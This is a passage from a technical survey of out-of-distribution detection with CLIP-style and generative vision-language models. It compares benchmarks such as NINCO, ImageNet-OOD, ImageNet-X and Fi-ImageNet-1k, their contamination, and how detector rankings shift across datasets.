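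That is only partly convincing. The first-stage prompt forbids the listed names but not narrower versions of them. One picture labelled "grand piano" shows the instrument's mechanism, and GPT-4o suggested and chose "grand piano mechanism" for it. A user who lists "grand piano" may well want that picture accepted. Including "African daisy" among CSP's negative labels is the same error, and NegRefine's subcategory check might prevent it here too. The FPR95 figures are also imprecise. With ReGuide, GPT-4o gave valid answers for only 80% of the images, so the 5% of ID images that set the threshold are probably about 16 pictures.

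### Long lists, class order and cost

CLIP reuses its stored class vectors, but a generative model has to process the whole list of class names again for every image and, in Kim and colleagues' design, also generate a confidence for every name. With 200 names, they estimate 5,350 input tokens and 1,936 output tokens per image. Running GPT-4o on 4,170 images cost $73, or about $17.50 per thousand images, and ReGuide raised the total to $107. Each name takes about ten output tokens, so a list of 1,000 names would require nearly 10,000 output tokens per image.

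Asking for a single name takes much less computation. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave several models all 1,000 ImageNet names and asked for the one that best described the main object. The models sometimes answered with a name outside the list. Earlier studies had counted such answers as errors, but Kisel and colleagues used a text encoder to replace each one with the nearest name on the list.

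They compared this with an open question that gave the model no list, and matched its answer to the nearest class name in the same way. The table shows accuracy on 31,250 validation images they relabelled by hand.

| Model | Open question | List, outside answers count as wrong | List, outside answers matched to a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
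| InternVL3.5 | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6% | 52.8% | 62.8% |

A long list helped GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 but hurt Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which did better when they could answer freely. All four were less accurate than SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model whose largest version reached 87.1%.

These results are for classification, since the models had to pick a class, but they also bear on using a model's answers to detect OOD images. If a model answers "malamute" and the list contains only "husky", the answer suggests that the image is OOD. Matching it to the nearest name would turn it into "husky" and remove that evidence. But rejecting every answer outside the list would also reject images whose objects the model had recognised. Matching recovered 10 points of accuracy for LLaVA-OneVision, so at least a tenth of all images would have been falsely rejected in this way.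 For GPT-4o, it recovered about 1 point. A sensible rule would have to distinguish synonyms of a listed class from names of other classes, which is also the hard part of choosing negative labels.

A second problem with open-ended questions is that the answers are often too general. If samoyed is a listed class, the answer "dog" doesn't reveal whether a picture shows a samoyed or an unlisted breed. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name cars and aircraft without a list, and almost 75% of its answers were correct but much too broad. The model could often have given a more specific answer, since the best of 64 attempts was considerably more specific. But telling it to be specific also produced more wrong answers.

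The order of the names also matters. Kim and colleagues sorted ImageNet-200 into groups such as birds and vehicles, then moved the group containing the right answer to the start or the end of the list. Compared with the original order, InternVL2-26B classified more accurately and had a higher AUROC when the right group came first. It did worse when that group came last or when the order was random.

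A user can't exploit this, because putting the right group first requires knowing the answer. The experiment also ordered the lists differently for ID and OOD images, since OOD images have no right group and their lists were in random order. The change in AUROC may therefore partly reflect the different orders rather than better recognition of unknown images. With nearly binary scores, even a small effect of order could move the share of accepted ID images across 95% and change FPR95 completely. A fair test should use the same orders for all images and report how much the results vary from one order to another.

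### Questions with no right answer

Researchers more often test generative VLMs on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few options. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) made such questions unanswerable in three ways.

| Problem | How they made the question unanswerable | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | removed the right option | 820 |
| Incompatible answer set | replaced all the options with those of another question | 919 |
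| Incompatible visual question | replaced the image with an unrelated one | 356 |

Removing the correct option is the same operation as Miller and colleagues' deletion of the true class name, and it leaves similar options in place. Replacing all the options is closer to far-OOD detection. Under the main measure, dual accuracy, a model succeeds only if it answers the original question correctly and declines to answer the altered one, so a model that always declines scores zero. Each question appears several times with the options rotated, and the model must be right every time.

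When the right option was absent and the prompt gave no hint of this, LLaVA-1.5 had a dual accuracy of 0.6%, although it answered 74.4% of ordinary questions correctly. Adding "None of the above" as an option raised its dual accuracy to 38.8%. For LLaVA-NeXT-34B, adding the option lowered dual accuracy from 53.2% to 29.9%, while an instruction to answer "None of the above" if all the options were wrong raised it to 55.2%. GPT-4V scored 49.0% with neither, 50.5% with the option and 56.1% with the instruction. No single wording was best for every model, so testing with only one may underrate some of them.

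In the final version of *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2025), Miyai, Yang and colleagues report that most models still struggled. Step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection helped the models whose weakness was in their language model.

*When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the absent-answer test with questions about videos and included models from 2025. These are the results on EgoSchema, a set of videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view.

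| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Detects absence, "None of the above" offered | Detects absence, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 60.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 21.0% | 1.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 74.8% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

Without a hint, the models almost never objected to the options. When "None of the above" was available, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about twice as well as GPT-4o but still chose a wrong option in roughly two out of five cases. The two models with the highest accuracy on ordinary questions were the worst at noticing a missing answer.

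Wang, Lin and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy without the "None of the above" option, so their results, unlike dual accuracy, don't show how often a model would choose it when a right answer was present. A model that always chose it would have a detection rate of 100%.

They also examined the probabilities the models gave each option, which could provide a finer score than a stated confidence. With the right answer removed, the models remained nearly as confident as before and gave the wrong options far more probability than "None of the above". Reading probabilities may therefore add little on questions like these. Step-by-step reasoning about each option helped more. On another set of videos, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's detection rate from 17.4% to 48.2%, but it also lengthened the average answer from 8 tokens to 1,057 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 67.0% to 63.9%.

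*OODBench* counts an object as OOD if it is marginal to the scene or looks unusual, such as a bicycle half hidden at the edge of a street. It uses about 40,000 yes-or-no questions to test whether a model can recognise, count and reason about such objects. In open-vocabulary detection, however, the bicycle is still ID if "bicycle" is on the class list. A poor result therefore suggests that a model may falsely reject listed classes, but doesn't show whether it would accept unlisted ones.

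How the images were selected also affects its difficulty. Several CLIP-like models scored the candidate objects, and the "hard" questions use objects that all of these models flagged as OOD. Many generative VLMs use the same kind of image encoder, so they would probably do badly on these images regardless of how well they can reject unknown classes.

### Text requests outside a list of intents

Voice assistants and customer-service systems perform the same task with text. They sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "account balance", and have to detect requests that fit none of them. Researchers call these requests out-of-scope, which corresponds to OOD.

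The usual test is CLINC150, which has 150 intents from ten areas of everyday life. The larger version of CLINC150 tests systems on 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, as *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes, although some studies discard the out-of-scope requests. The prompt for a language model is built the same way as for images. For example, *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) lists the possible intents and defines an out-of-scope label, with no training examples.

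*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted in this way, with two classifiers trained on labelled requests, including out-of-scope ones. One is RoBERTa, a pretrained language model trained further on the task, and the other uses only word counts. The last column of the table is calculated from the recall and F1 reported in the paper.

| System | Correct intent, in-scope requests | Out-of-scope requests caught | In-scope requests wrongly rejected |
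|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 90.7% | 36.4% | about 1% |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | about 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | about 3.5% |

Without any training examples, Claude accepted 14% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 42% for RoBERTa. But Claude also rejected about 160 valid requests, while RoBERTa rejected about ten. Claude still accepted about 96% of valid requests, close to the 95% at which FPR95 is measured. Rejecting RoBERTa's answers below a confidence threshold, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline does, would lower the 42% but also reject more valid requests. Rodrigues and Vas did not report such a threshold, so part of Claude's lead may come from how readily each system rejected requests.

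The advantage of a prompt is clearer when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two halves and trained RoBERTa on one. It correctly classified 96.8% of requests from that half and none from the other, because it had no outputs for the new intents. Claude, given the list of intents for each half, scored 94.3% and 93.9%.

Each request to Claude took about a second, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa, and a thousand requests to Claude cost $0.25. Rodrigues and Vas suggest having a fast classifier handle ordinary requests and pass doubtful ones to the language model. This saves most of the cost, but an out-of-scope request that the classifier confidently assigns to a listed intent would never reach the language model.

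## Which test sets measure progress?

Researchers evaluate most CLIP-based detectors on the same test, which uses ImageNet-1k as the class list and draws unknown images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Huang and Li created parts of it in 2021 by picking 110 plant species from iNaturalist and 50 types of scene from Places that they believed ImageNet did not cover. SUN also contains scenes, and Textures has 5,640 images sorted by 47 patterns, such as "striped" and "honeycombed".

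These images cover little of what a user might encounter. All 10,000 iNaturalist images show plants, and ImageNet has few plant classes, so a detector that rejects any plant will do well. NegLabel already has an FPR95 of 1.9% on this set, leaving almost no room for improvement. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection…*, compared nine CLIP-based detectors on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a more varied photo collection. AUROC ranged from 90.4% to 94.8% on these sets, and from 60.4% to 82.5% on two harder ones, SSB-hard and NINCO.

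### Known classes among the unknown images

Many of the supposedly unknown images show a listed class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) looked through 400 random images from each of eleven test sets, not including SUN, and counted those that contain an object from any ImageNet class, leaving out unclear cases. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the FPR95 of a detector that rejects every truly unknown image and accepts 95% of the images that show a listed class, as it does with other ID images.

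| Test set | Images that show a listed class | FPR95 of an otherwise perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% |

Some whole categories overlap with ImageNet's classes. Places has a "hayfield" category, although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and its underwater scenes mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes. In other images, an object from one of these classes happens to be present, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures. Removing four overlapping categories from Textures lowered its share of overlapping images only from 25.6% to 20.0%.

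One of these images shows a desert road that is empty except for a pole, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A Vision Transformer (ViT) recognises the pole with high confidence, so a maximum-softmax detector accepts the image. ResNet-50, an older network, misses the pole, and its top probability stays below the 38% threshold, so the detector rejects the image. The test set labels the image OOD, so accepting it counts as a false positive and rejecting it counts as a success, even though only the ViT identified the pole.

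Test images that contain in-distribution objects lower the measured performance of good detectors most. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed these contaminated images from their Places sample, the ViT's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with the maximum-softmax score and by 26.3 points with Mahalanobis distance. On Species, more than 85% of the images counted as one strong detector's false positives contained an in-distribution object.

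The counts also mean that a lower average on the four-dataset test is no longer clear evidence of a better detector. Even if SUN had no contamination, the otherwise perfect detector would average about 21%. AdaNeg, CoEvo, TINS and the other detectors that learn from the test stream have reported averages between 6.7% and 18.9%, which they can reach only by rejecting many images that show listed classes. NegLabel's FPR95 on Places is 35.6%, so it must reject at least about 40% of the contaminated images there. Some of these rejections may suit a user who doesn't want a landscape accepted because of a distant pole.

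### Checking every image by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a test set of 5,879 images from 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. They displayed a classifier's five best guesses beside each image to help them remember ImageNet's thousand classes. They removed any image in which an object from those classes was even partly visible, along with all doubtful cases.

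They also read the class names strictly. Photos of Sumatran orangutans can't count as unknown, because ImageNet's class name includes the word "orangutan", even though the Latin name beside it refers only to the Bornean species. They applied the same check to the eleven older sets and released 2,715 images that passed. These images make up the "Clean" set on which Ansari and colleagues tested NegRefine.

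NINCO's classes show where a detector fails. The best detector in the study, a ViT with Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of doughnuts. The ViT often classified the fur seals as sea lions and the doughnuts as bagels. The fur seals can be recognised, since a ViT trained with the full ImageNet's class names labelled 92% of them "fur seal".

The study adds 17 "unit tests" made of synthetic images, such as plain black or white frames, which a broken camera might produce. A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Several methods that did well on photographs failed here. For example, ViM with a pretrained ViT rejected every black image but accepted every white one.

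NINCO removes contamination, but its images still come from different sources than the in-distribution images. More than half of its classes come from Species, whose photographs were taken for iNaturalist, and others come from collections of food or nursing-home objects. A detector might respond to the style of these photographs rather than to what they show. The 64 classes are also a hand-picked sample, and results vary so much between them that a different choice could change the average considerably.

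### Unknown images from ImageNet's own family

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, reduced the difference in style by taking their unknown images from the full ImageNet, whose makers collected all 21,841 classes in the same way. They selected classes in four steps:

1. Remove the thousand listed classes and everything above or below them in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" goes, for example, because "ice cream" is listed.
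2. Remove all living things, because WordNet's hierarchy is unreliable for them. It does not record that cattle are herbivores, so pictures of cattle could enter under "herbivore".
3. Remove classes that fall under a broad category the classifier may have learned. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and a cat would then be a known animal with an unusual appearance.
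4. Look at 50 random images from candidate classes and drop those that people cannot tell from a listed class, such as violas and violins.

This took about 26 hours of manual work and left 31,807 images of 637 classes.

For conventional classifiers, three newer detection scores beat the maximum-softmax baseline on OpenImage-O by 3.3 to 5.5 points of AUROC, averaged over 13 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the same three ranged from 0.7 points better than the baseline to 0.3 points worse, and the best of all nine scores gained only 0.9. Much of the apparent progress on OpenImage-O may therefore have come from detecting a change in the source of the photographs.

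Maximum logit's 0.7-point gain came from giving higher scores to ImageNet images that the classifier had mislabelled. It ranked unknown images almost identically to maximum softmax. Under the class-list definition, the mislabelled images are ID and a detector should accept them, but a user who wants the detector to catch wrong labels would be worse off with maximum logit.

Yang and colleagues also enlarged a photo of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and its maximum-softmax score still ranked it above 95% of the unknown images. ViM ranked the photo above more than 99% of them before the enlargement, but above only 62% afterwards.

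ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, so it can't test whether a detector separates a malamute from a husky, or any unlisted animal from a listed one.

SSB-hard does include such cases. It is the harder part of a benchmark that *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposed to separate new classes from other changes in the images. It has 49,000 images of 980 classes that lie close to ImageNet's thousand in WordNet. But choosing classes this way also brings in listed classes under other names. For example, "rainbow lorikeet" counts as unknown, although "lorikeet" is on the list. Because 41.6% of its images are contaminated, SSB-hard partly measures how often a detector fails to recognise known classes.

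### OpenOOD v1.5 and altered images

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues combine several of these sets, using SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. They leave out SUN and Places. They reserve 5,000 ImageNet images and 1,763 OpenImage-O images so that methods can be tuned without the test images. Tuning may still favour far-OOD detection, because the reserved OOD images come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD sets.

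Reporting near-OOD and far-OOD results separately is useful because progress on one does not carry over fully to the other. ASH simplifies a network's internal activations before scoring. Compared with the maximum-softmax baseline, it raised the far-OOD AUROC of a ResNet-50 from 85.2% to 95.7%, but the near-OOD AUROC only from 76.0% to 78.2%. The near-OOD average weights SSB-hard and NINCO equally even though SSB-hard is heavily contaminated, so it is better to report those two sets separately as well.

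OpenOOD v1.5 also has a full-spectrum version, in which a detector must accept altered images of listed classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced this requirement because earlier benchmarks either left such images out or counted them as OOD, even though models are meant to generalise beyond their training images.

The unknown images stay the same, but three more groups join the ID images:

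- **ImageNet-C** has photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. The benchmark uses 10,000 of them.
- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings.
- **ImageNet-V2** has 10,000 new photographs of the thousand classes, collected to resemble the original validation set.

Of the 95,000 ID images, 45,000 are ordinary ImageNet images and nearly a third come from ImageNet-R, which covers only 200 of the classes. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how a detector handles changes of style in those 200 classes.

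Yang and colleagues found that conventional classifiers struggle to distinguish altered images of listed classes from images of unlisted ones. They treated only altered images as ID and ImageNet-OOD as unknown. With ImageNet-R as the ID set, the maximum-softmax score had an AUROC of 48.0% and ViM had 35.9%. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually scores a painting of a listed class as more likely to be unknown than a photograph of an unlisted one.

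The full-spectrum test corrects a bias in favor of detectors that respond to style, but it can introduce a bias against them. Many of its ID images are altered, while its unknown images are ordinary photographs. A detector that responds to style will reject the altered ID images and accept the ordinary unknown ones, so it gets a poor score even if it can also tell the classes apart. To measure the two abilities separately, the test also needs altered images of unknown classes.

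### Splitting ImageNet in half

Noda and colleagues built three benchmarks that match the known and unknown images in this way. For ImageNet-X, they grouped ImageNet's thousand classes under 558 parent classes in WordNet and split each group between a known half and an unknown half. For example, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are unknown. Each half has 500 classes and 25,000 validation images, and most unknown classes have a close relative among the known ones. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, so both the known and unknown sets contain altered images.

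The table gives AUROC for seven of the nine detectors. The near-OOD column pools SSB-hard and NINCO, but it mostly reflects SSB-hard, which supplies 89% of the images.

| Method | Far-OOD | Near-OOD | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| GL-MCM | 92.1% | 67.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 71.8% |
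| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| LoCoOp (few-shot) | 93.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| NegPrompt (few-shot) | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |

NegLabel is the best method on the far sets but does worse than MCM on ImageNet-X, where the unknown images show the sibling classes that NegLabel's negative labels leave out. A researcher who looked only at the usual suite would choose NegLabel over NegPrompt, but NegPrompt does almost 9 points better on ImageNet-X.

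Altered images lowered every method's AUROC by 3.7 to 7.3 points but hardly changed the ranking. The average drop was 5.9 points for few-shot methods and 5.3 for zero-shot ones, and CLIPN, a zero-shot method, had the largest drop. These results are weak evidence for Noda and colleagues' conclusion that few-shot methods drop more because they adapt to the style of their training images.

ImageNet-X removes most differences in style between the known and unknown classes, but both halves contain ImageNet's labelling errors. Each image also has only one label, so an image that shows both a known and an unknown object can still count as unknown.

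Their third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, applies the idea to wildlife-camera photos, where the camera's location changes, and to satellite images, where the year changes. CLIP names the right class for only 8% to 15% of the known wildlife images and 20% to 23% of the satellite images. All nine detectors had an AUROC between 51% and 57% on the satellite images, so this test shows that CLIP is unsuited to the task but can't be used to rank the detectors. In the wildlife test, the unknown half includes a class for pictures with no animal, so a detector can raise its score just by detecting empty scenes.

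### Unknown images inside ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, published in September 2026, builds a test set from ImageNet's labelling errors. An earlier project, ReImageNet, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Its annotators marked 474 of these "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 "uncertain".

Neither mark proves that an image is OOD, so new annotators examined all 2,597. For each image they had a description written by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the listed classes that a VLM ranked closest to the image, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label. The check had three stages:

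1. Two annotators independently judged each image to be OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call it OOD, they had to name a specific class outside the list and find no listed object anywhere in the picture.
2. If they agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. Unless all three then agreed, the image counted as ambiguous.

They found 655 OOD images, 962 ID images and 980 ambiguous ones. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside the list, 42% contained a listed object. The 655 OOD images show 522 classes, and 58% of the images show animals. In 358 cases, the true class is a close sibling of the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel". The rest include odder mistakes, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

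The ID images are the 48,365 validation images that are neither OOD nor ambiguous. With this ID set, the best of 30 supervised classifiers, each tested with 21 detection scores, had an FPR95 of 64.4%. EVA02-L, another strong classifier, had 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The next table gives FPR95 for four of the eight VLMs and the average of all eight. The column for class names alone gives the best of seven scores, including MCM and GL-MCM. The other columns use NegLabel's score with different negative labels.

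| Model | Class names alone | Distant WordNet words | Generated siblings | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 76.3% | 77.3% | 55.1% | 9.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 71.8% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Average of eight | 77.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 13.8% |

With generated siblings, SigLIP 2 does better than every supervised classifier, although it was not trained on ImageNet's labelled images. Combining the siblings with WordNet words lowers its FPR95 by only another 0.1 points. The supervised classifiers may also be at a disadvantage because ImageNet's training images went through the same labelling process and probably contain similar errors, so some classifiers may have learned to label tayras as weasels.

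### Missing names or weak features?

The last column shows what a model can do when given the 522 names. Nobody would know these names in advance, so this is not a usable detector. With them, SigLIP 2 accepts only about 39 of the 655 images, so its image and text vectors contain nearly all the information needed to separate these unknown classes from the listed ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* concludes that the choice of negative labels, rather than the model's representation, limits detection.

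This is convincing for the largest models but only partly true for CLIP-B/16, which still accepts a third of the unknown images when it has the correct names. Most published detectors use CLIP-B/16, so some of their errors on near-OOD images would remain even with better names.

The 45-point gap between generated siblings and correct names also has two possible causes. The generated list may lack the right name. It also has about 19,600 names, compared with 522 in the correct list, so it has far more chances to match an ID image by accident, which forces the threshold down. The paper's results suggest that both matter. Generating more siblings per class stopped helping somewhere between 20 and 40, and using all of them, about 74 per class, raised the average FPR95 to 60.9%. Adding the 522 correct names to the full generated list would separate the two causes. If FPR95 stayed high, finding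 more names would not be enough.

The same vocabularies rank differently on other test sets, so a single test set can make either choice look clearly better. On iNaturalist's plants, average FPR95 is 1.2% with distant WordNet words and 40.4% with generated siblings, almost the reverse of the results on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

With only 655 images, chance matters. If a detector accepts a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn images, the standard error of that share is

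$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{655}} \approx 1.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 3.7 points either way. This is small compared with the gap between 65.0% on this test set and 16.9% on NINCO, but larger than the difference between 64.4% and 65.0%, which is four images. The paper checks the formula on 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the 14 other test sets, and the results vary about as much as the formula predicts.

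The formula doesn't account for how the images were selected. Each one is in the set because the people who built ImageNet mistakenly accepted it as an example of a listed class. An FPR95 of 65% therefore describes performance on images that had already fooled people, and a user should expect far fewer mistakes on ordinary unknown images. The set also excludes ambiguous images, so every remaining image shows something the annotators could name with the help of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also generated the sibling names, so those names may fit the labels unusually well. The numbers of WordNet words and siblings were chosen using this test set. According to the paper, the images will be released only after a journal or conference accepts it.

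### Leaks and pretraining

Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes can give misleading results if the detector has already learned from the "unknown" classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports this problem in a test on scanned documents. The test treated memos as unknown, although the model had trained on memos and the detector used them as examples of known documents. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, and it rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model.

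The proposed test for such leaks looks for two results together. If a class has leaked, a simple classifier given labelled ID and OOD examples should separate them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 95%, because the underlying model learned to recognise that class. Detectors given only the ID examples should do badly, with the best AUROC below 65%, because those examples include the leaked class. In an experiment with ResNet-50 and ViT models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

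Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairings of known and unknown datasets. The test flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and only with one of the two networks. This pair has no leak but is naturally hard, because CIFAR-100's narrow classes cover much of what CIFAR-10 contains. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate. The surer check is to remove the suspect class from the detector's examples and see whether its score recovers. In the experiment with deliberate leaks, this check was correct for all 20 classes.

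The audit did not include ImageNet, so it doesn't rule out leaks in ImageNet-X or SSB-hard. MCM can't have this kind of leak because it stores no examples of known images. But results on ImageNet-X would be invalid for a detector that stores them, or for a prompt trained on all thousand ImageNet classes, unless the researcher first removed the 500 unknown classes.

The class list defines what is OOD, so a test with Great Pyrenees dogs as unknowns is valid even though CLIP has surely seen the breed in pretraining. That exposure may even help a detector identify images whose correct label is missing from the list.

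If a model saw the unknown classes during pretraining, a good score on them doesn't show how the detector would handle an object that was absent from the pretraining data. It also doesn't show that one scoring method is better than another if the two use models with different pretraining. The problem is more serious if the pretraining data included the test images themselves. A model trained on a picture of a tayra with the caption "tayra" may match that picture to its name better than it would match a new one, which could make the results with correct names too optimistic. The annotators of *Fi-ImageNet-1k* used reverse image search partly to find exact copies online, and any picture with such a copy could also be in a web-scale training set.

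Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether exposure to a class during pretraining affects how well supervised models detect it as out-of-distribution. They divided NINCO's classes by whether the full ImageNet contains them and compared networks with and without pretraining on it. With Mahalanobis distance, pretraining lowered a ViT's FPR95 by 34 points on the classes in the full ImageNet and 25 points on the others. For ConvNeXt-B, the reductions were 14 and 28 points. Pretraining helped both networks on both groups of classes, with no consistent extra benefit for the classes it covered, though one group has only nine classes.

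| Test set | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | whether a detector rejects plants, scenes and patterns, and how it compares with older published results | small improvements, or whether a rejected image from Places or Textures was really unknown |
| NINCO | errors on 64 hand-checked classes, one class at a time | performance on a broad range of classes, or without differences in photographic style |
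| ImageNet-OOD | detection of unlisted objects and scenes with little change of style | anything about unlisted animals or plants |
| SSB-hard | rough performance on a large number of near classes | true error rates, because 41.6% of its images show a listed class |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | whether gains on far-OOD images extend to near-OOD ones, under fixed rules for tuning | near-OOD error rates free of SSB-hard's contamination |
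| OpenOOD v1.5, full-spectrum | whether a detector still accepts altered images of listed classes | whether a poor score comes from sensitivity to style or from confusing classes |
| ImageNet-X | separation of sibling classes from the same collection | performance with all thousand names, or free of ImageNet's labelling errors |
| ImageNet-FS-X | the same separation when known and unknown images are both altered | performance on changes other than those in its three source sets |
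| Wilds-FS-X | whether a model is usable at all on wildlife or satellite images | which detector is better when the model can't recognise the listed classes |
| *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | performance on unknown images that people have mistaken for listed classes, and how much better names could help | error rates in ordinary use, or differences of a few points between detectors |

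## Does the best detector on ImageNet stay the best elsewhere?

Most studies rank detectors with ImageNet's classes as the class list, but a user may want to sort birds, satellite images or medical scans. De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets, with the same code and image processing, to check whether the ranking stays the same. It changed repeatedly, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset.

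### How the audit compares datasets

All seven detectors ran on CLIP-B/16. A second comparison added SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, but only for the five detectors that need neither a word list nor ID images. On the older four-dataset ImageNet test, the audit's versions of MCM and NegLabel came within 1.2 points of their published FPR95, so faulty implementations are unlikely to explain the reversals.

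ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits) have native tests, which use the unknown images that OpenOOD v1.5 pairs with each dataset. The other twelve datasets have reference-shift tests, which all take their unknown images from ImageNet's OpenOOD sets and change only the known images and the class list.

The reference-shift tests don't remove overlapping classes. If the known images are paintings and "flower" is on the list, a photograph of a flower still counts as unknown, although it is ID under the class-list definition. De la Jara and colleagues call them stress tests for this reason. A high FPR95 on paintings or sketches may partly mean that a detector follows the class list correctly.

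For each dataset, they averaged FPR95 over the sets of unknown images, then gave every dataset equal weight in the overall average. They left out one dataset, a collection of textures, because some of its unknown images came from the same collection. The table shows five of the other sixteen datasets. MSP here is the softmax score at CLIP's own low temperature. Mahalanobis distance uses unlabelled ID images, which CLIP sorts into classes.

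| Detector | ImageNet-1k | CUB-200 (birds) | EuroSAT (satellite) | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Average of 16 | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68% | 77% | 98% | 87% | 35% | 63.7% | 98% |
| Maximum logit | 75% | 2% | 61% | 65% | 24% | 51.3% | 100% |
| Energy | 97% | 21% | 22% | 78% | 33% | 68.1% | 100% |
| MCM | 61% | 23% | 98% | 83% | 32% | 55.8% | 98% |
| GL-MCM | 51% | 47% | 88% | 68% | 32% | 52.4% | 96% |
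| NegLabel | 47% | 2% | 38% | 89% | 70% | 36.5% | 89% |
| Mahalanobis | 96% | 2% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 34.9% | 96% |

Mahalanobis distance has the lowest average but is nearly useless on ImageNet-1k. A user who chose a detector by its average alone would miss this.

### ImageNet, birds and satellite images

On ImageNet-1k, GL-MCM is the best of the detectors that use only class names. With a thousand varied names, an image of a known class usually matches one name much better than the rest, while an image of an unknown class has no match that stands out. How much the best match stands out therefore separates the two groups well. Energy fails because it mostly measures the average match.

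On CUB-200, maximum logit does best because the score of the best-matching species separates birds from other images almost perfectly. MSP does worst because other species usually match nearly as well as the best one. Adding patches, which helps on ImageNet, doubles MCM's FPR95 on CUB-200.

The ImageNet result reverses on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. When De la Jara and colleagues repeated the test with all the images, energy had an AUROC of 95.9% and MCM had 20.2%. MCM's AUROC is far below the 50% expected by chance, although they describe MCM as close to chance on such data. This means MCM usually scores an unknown image as more familiar than a satellite image.

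An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a satellite image has similarities of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21 to "forest", "river" and "highway", and a close-up of a plant has 0.24, 0.14 and 0.13. The satellite image has the higher average, so energy ranks it first. The plant has a much larger gap between its best match and the other two, so MCM ranks the plant first. Maximum logit combines the average with this gap, which conflict here, and its AUROC of 69.3% lies between those of the other two methods.

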